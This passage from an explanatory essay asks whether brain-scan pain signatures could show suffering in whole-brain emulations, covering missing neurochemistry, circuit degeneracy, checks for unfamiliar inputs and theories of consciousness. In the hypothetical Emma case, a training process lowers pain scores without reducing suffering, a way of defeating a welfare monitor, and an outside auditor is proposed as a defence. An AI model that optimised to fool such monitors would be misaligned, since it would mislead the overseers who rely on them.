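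A seizure usually also raises firing rates. If they rise equally everywhere, the score is the size of the rise multiplied by the sum of all the map's weights. That sum is an arbitrary by-product of how the map was made, so the score would be meaningless whether it was high or low.

People usually lose consciousness during a seizure that spreads across the whole brain, which is some reason to think that an emulation in this state would not be in agony. A small burst of synchrony in the upper rear part of the insula could be worse. Electrical stimulation there sometimes makes people feel pain, so uncontrolled firing might hurt an emulation, and a high pain-signature score would then be correct. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by checking the timing of the spikes, which the simulation already records.

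### Missing neuromodulators and glia

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, serotonin and the body's own opioids, are chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond. The fly model treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as if they only excited their neighbours. Eon Systems acknowledges that hormones, learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

A wiring diagram alone can't show how signals will spread through a nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in a worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside their synapses.

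Leaving brain chemicals out of an emulation could make a high pain score more or less accurate. Without opioids to dampen the signals, an emulated footballer with a gashed shin might feel the injury immediately. A high score would then be right for the emulation, though wrong for the original player. Leaving out the chemicals that keep a brain awake could instead produce an emulation that processes injury signals without being conscious of them, so a high score might be a false alarm.

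In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of Eon's announcement, one reader expected brains to tolerate imperfect copying because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete or blur many of their connections. Another replied that such errors are mostly independent, whereas a missing signalling pathway can push the whole brain in the same direction, as a tiny dose of LSD does.

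The reply is right about a weighted sum. If each voxel has an independent error of typical size σ, the typical error in the score is:

σ √(Σᵢ wᵢ²)

If every voxel is off by the same amount b, the error is b Σᵢ wᵢ. With 10,000 voxels each weighted 0.01, the first error is σ and the second is 100b. Real maps have positive and negative weights, which partly cancel in the second formula. But a missing chemical wouldn't affect every region equally, so researchers couldn't rely on the errors cancelling.

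Nobody knows how much an emulation needs glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and developers may leave them out to save money. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect developers to trade detail against cost, and want standard tests of both the neural activity and the emulated person's skills. They point out that some processes, such as the control of local blood flow, might have effects too subtle to notice in behaviour. This matters for welfare because a developer could drop a process that affects how the emulation feels but not how well it performs, much as a person in constant pain can still pass an arithmetic test.

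### No spinal cord or body

Eon's simulated fly has no ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in this cord help turn the brain's commands into coordinated steps. Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a newer wiring diagram of a male fly includes the cord, so future models could add it.

If an emulation has no spinal cord to amplify or dampen injury signals, its builders have to decide how strongly each injury should drive the brain. Eon's team chose the equivalent settings for its fly by hand, and describes such choices as somewhat arbitrary. If the builders of a human emulation set them too high, a grazed knee could send the brain as strong a signal as a severe burn. The score would be high, and the emulation might well be in severe pain.

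An emulation without a body would receive no signals from limbs, heart or lungs. It could still feel pain, since many people who lose an arm or leg feel pain where it used to be. The NPS, which is weakest for chronic pain, could easily miss such lasting pain. Fear, however, might be reduced. The women without amygdalas panicked when carbon dioxide made them feel they were suffocating, and an emulation without lungs would not receive that signal unless someone simulated it.

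A simulated body can also make behaviour misleading. In Eon's fly, controllers trained in advance produce the detailed movements of walking and grooming. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script with rules for dust and sugar could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. Conversely, objects that rapidly approach the fly's eyes activate escape neurons in the brain model, but an observer would see no attempt to flee because the company has not yet given the body an escape response.

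### Different circuits with the same output

A simulated animal can move realistically even when its simulated brain comes from another species. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of a nematode worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body. They fed signals from the body's 148 sensors into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a separate artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. The virtual fly walked much like a real one.

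All the learning took place in the added network. Brunton and colleagues think randomly connected neurons would have done as well as the worm's, though one reviewer pointed out that they hadn't tested this. Another asked whether anything in the trained model could have shown that it was meaningless if its makers hadn't already known. Anyone who applies a pain marker to an emulation faces the same problem.

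One solution is to compare the simulated neurons with real ones. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* requires their activity to match both when the fly is performing a task and when it isn't. This is a much stronger test than watching the fly walk, but it also has limits.

The neuroscientist Eve Marder studies the nerve circuits that control the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of one of these circuits, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and cell properties. Very different combinations produced almost identical rhythms. In later experiments by Marder's group, circuits from different crabs kept similar rhythms at normal temperatures but broke down in different ways when they became too hot.

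This suggests that an emulation needn't have exactly the right value for every synapse. But an emulation that matches a person's brain at rest may have the wrong underlying parameters and behave differently under stress, including severe pain. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, and recommend disturbing individual neurons to see how the rest respond. For a pain marker, the most relevant test would be to compare the emulation with its original during pain, at several intensities, using data that wasn't used to build it.

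### Checking for unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can at least check whether an image resembles those that the marker learned from. For a signature built from components, like the NPS, a common measure of distance is:

D = √[Σₖ (zₖ − mₖ)² / sₖ²]

Here zₖ is how strongly component k appears in the new image, mₖ is its average in the training images, and sₖ is how much it usually varies. Suppose two components both average 0, and the first varies by 2 and the second by 0.5. An image with values of 4 and 0 has a distance of 2, which is a little unusual. An image with values of 0 and 4 has a distance of 8, which is very unusual, although both images are equally far from the average in absolute terms.

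The distance covers only activity that the components can describe. The rest needs a separate check, because it has no effect on the score at all. Any image x can be split into a part p that some combination of the components reproduces and a remainder r. The NPS's weights are themselves a combination of its components, so the remainder always contributes zero:

S = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ

An emulation could therefore have a huge amount of activity of a kind that never appeared in the 80 training images without changing its score. Researchers should report the size of r alongside the score. To decide how large is too large, they would have to test people outside the training group, since every new brain differs somewhat from those in the group.

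A failed check is a reason to distrust the score, but it isn't evidence that the emulation is comfortable. Researchers trained the NPS only on healthy people whose arms were heated, so the brain activity of someone passing a kidney stone might well fail the check. Researchers who ignored every image that failed could miss the worst pain.

Passing the check doesn't validate the score either. TRIBE v2, the AI model that predicts brain scans, might pass it even though it simulates no neurons, and many different patterns of firing produce the same voxel values. A check on individual neurons would catch more of the differences in firing, but it would need neuron recordings from people reporting their pain, and such recordings cover only a tiny part of the brain.

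### Emma's training

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad describe a case in which nearly every reading of brain activity would be unfamiliar. They imagine that in 2080 a company called OpenMind builds Emma, a human emulation, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Many of her settings start as averages across the volunteers, so her first states are too incoherent to include clear beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mind resembles that of a person in a dream or a psychosis. She needs roughly another million years of activity before she thinks coherently.

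Bradley and Saad doubt that monitoring Emma for human pain states would reliably protect her, because for much of her training her states are well outside the normal human range. They also raise the possibility of "alien harms", which humans can't experience or even imagine. No volunteer could rate such a state, so researchers would have no reports to train a marker on.

OpenMind also has an incentive to prevent only the appearance of suffering, and its automated training already changes her neural settings whenever overseers object to something. If they objected to high pain scores, the training would favour any change that lowered the scores, including changes that did not reduce the suffering.

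Such changes could be small. In the toy brain, the smallest adjustment that makes the burn score the same as harmless warmth changes the activity from (2, 1, −1) to (1, 0.2, −0.4). A real signature has many thousands of voxels, so the adjustment to each could be far smaller. In the adults that Duff and colleagues tested, the match between brain images and the NPS was only about 0.02 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Removing the matching part would bring the score to zero but alter the image by only about 2% of its overall size. Much of a real image is noise, so the 2% figure understates how much of the genuine response would have to change. Still, a training process that can adjust every neuron could easily produce such a change.

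Asking Emma wouldn't solve the problem, because OpenMind could also train her to say she is happy. An outside auditor could help by using markers the company had never seen and so couldn't train against. That would make the score harder to manipulate, but the auditor would still have to interpret states that no human has been in.

### Could a simulation feel anything?

Everything so far assumes that an emulation could feel something. Functionalists think it could, because they hold that a mental state depends on its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states, whatever the system is made of. Linssen and Koene write as functionalists when they say that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would experience sensations, but they assume, without defending the assumption, that emulation is feasible.

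David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for this kind of view. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person would still say that a burn hurts as much as before. If the pain had faded during the replacement, the person would be badly wrong about their own experience while reasoning normally, which Chalmers finds implausible.

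On the biological view, feeling depends on some property of living tissue, or at least of a brain's physical make-up, that a program doesn't reproduce. John Searle pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Functionalists reply that a simulated calculator really does add, so a simulation can reproduce some things. The two sides disagree about whether pain is more like wetness or addition. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips doesn't settle this, because each chip is a physical device that does a neuron's work inside a living brain, while a simulated neuron is a set of numbers that a processor updates.

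The same score means different things on the two views. On the biological view, a positive score shows only that the software has copied the activity that accompanies pain in people. A negative score is equally uninformative about suffering, because on this view the software cannot suffer.

Someone who is unsure which view is right can separate the two uncertainties:

P(suffering) = h × p

Here h is the probability that the emulation can feel anything, and p is the probability that it is suffering if it can. A marker reading changes p but not h, because the simulated activity, and therefore the score, would be the same whether or not the emulation can feel. If h is 30% and a strong positive reading raises p from 10% to 90%, the probability of suffering (h × p) rises from 3% to 27%. Even a perfectly accurate marker couldn't raise it above 30%.

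Functionalism doesn't make every reading trustworthy either. Under functionalism, an emulation would feel what its original feels only if it copies the right causal organisation, and functionalists disagree about how much detail that includes. Two of Marder's circuits that produce the same rhythm with different synapses share an organisation only if it is described coarsely. After a Reddit user suggested that people were torturing a virtual fly brain, Mineault stated flatly that such brains are not conscious. A functionalist could agree, since the current models leave out so much.

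But on a functionalist view, a more complete emulation with serious faults might still have experiences, and these would depend on its actual organisation rather than the one its builders intended. A low score from a marker trained on healthy humans would then be weak evidence that it wasn't suffering.
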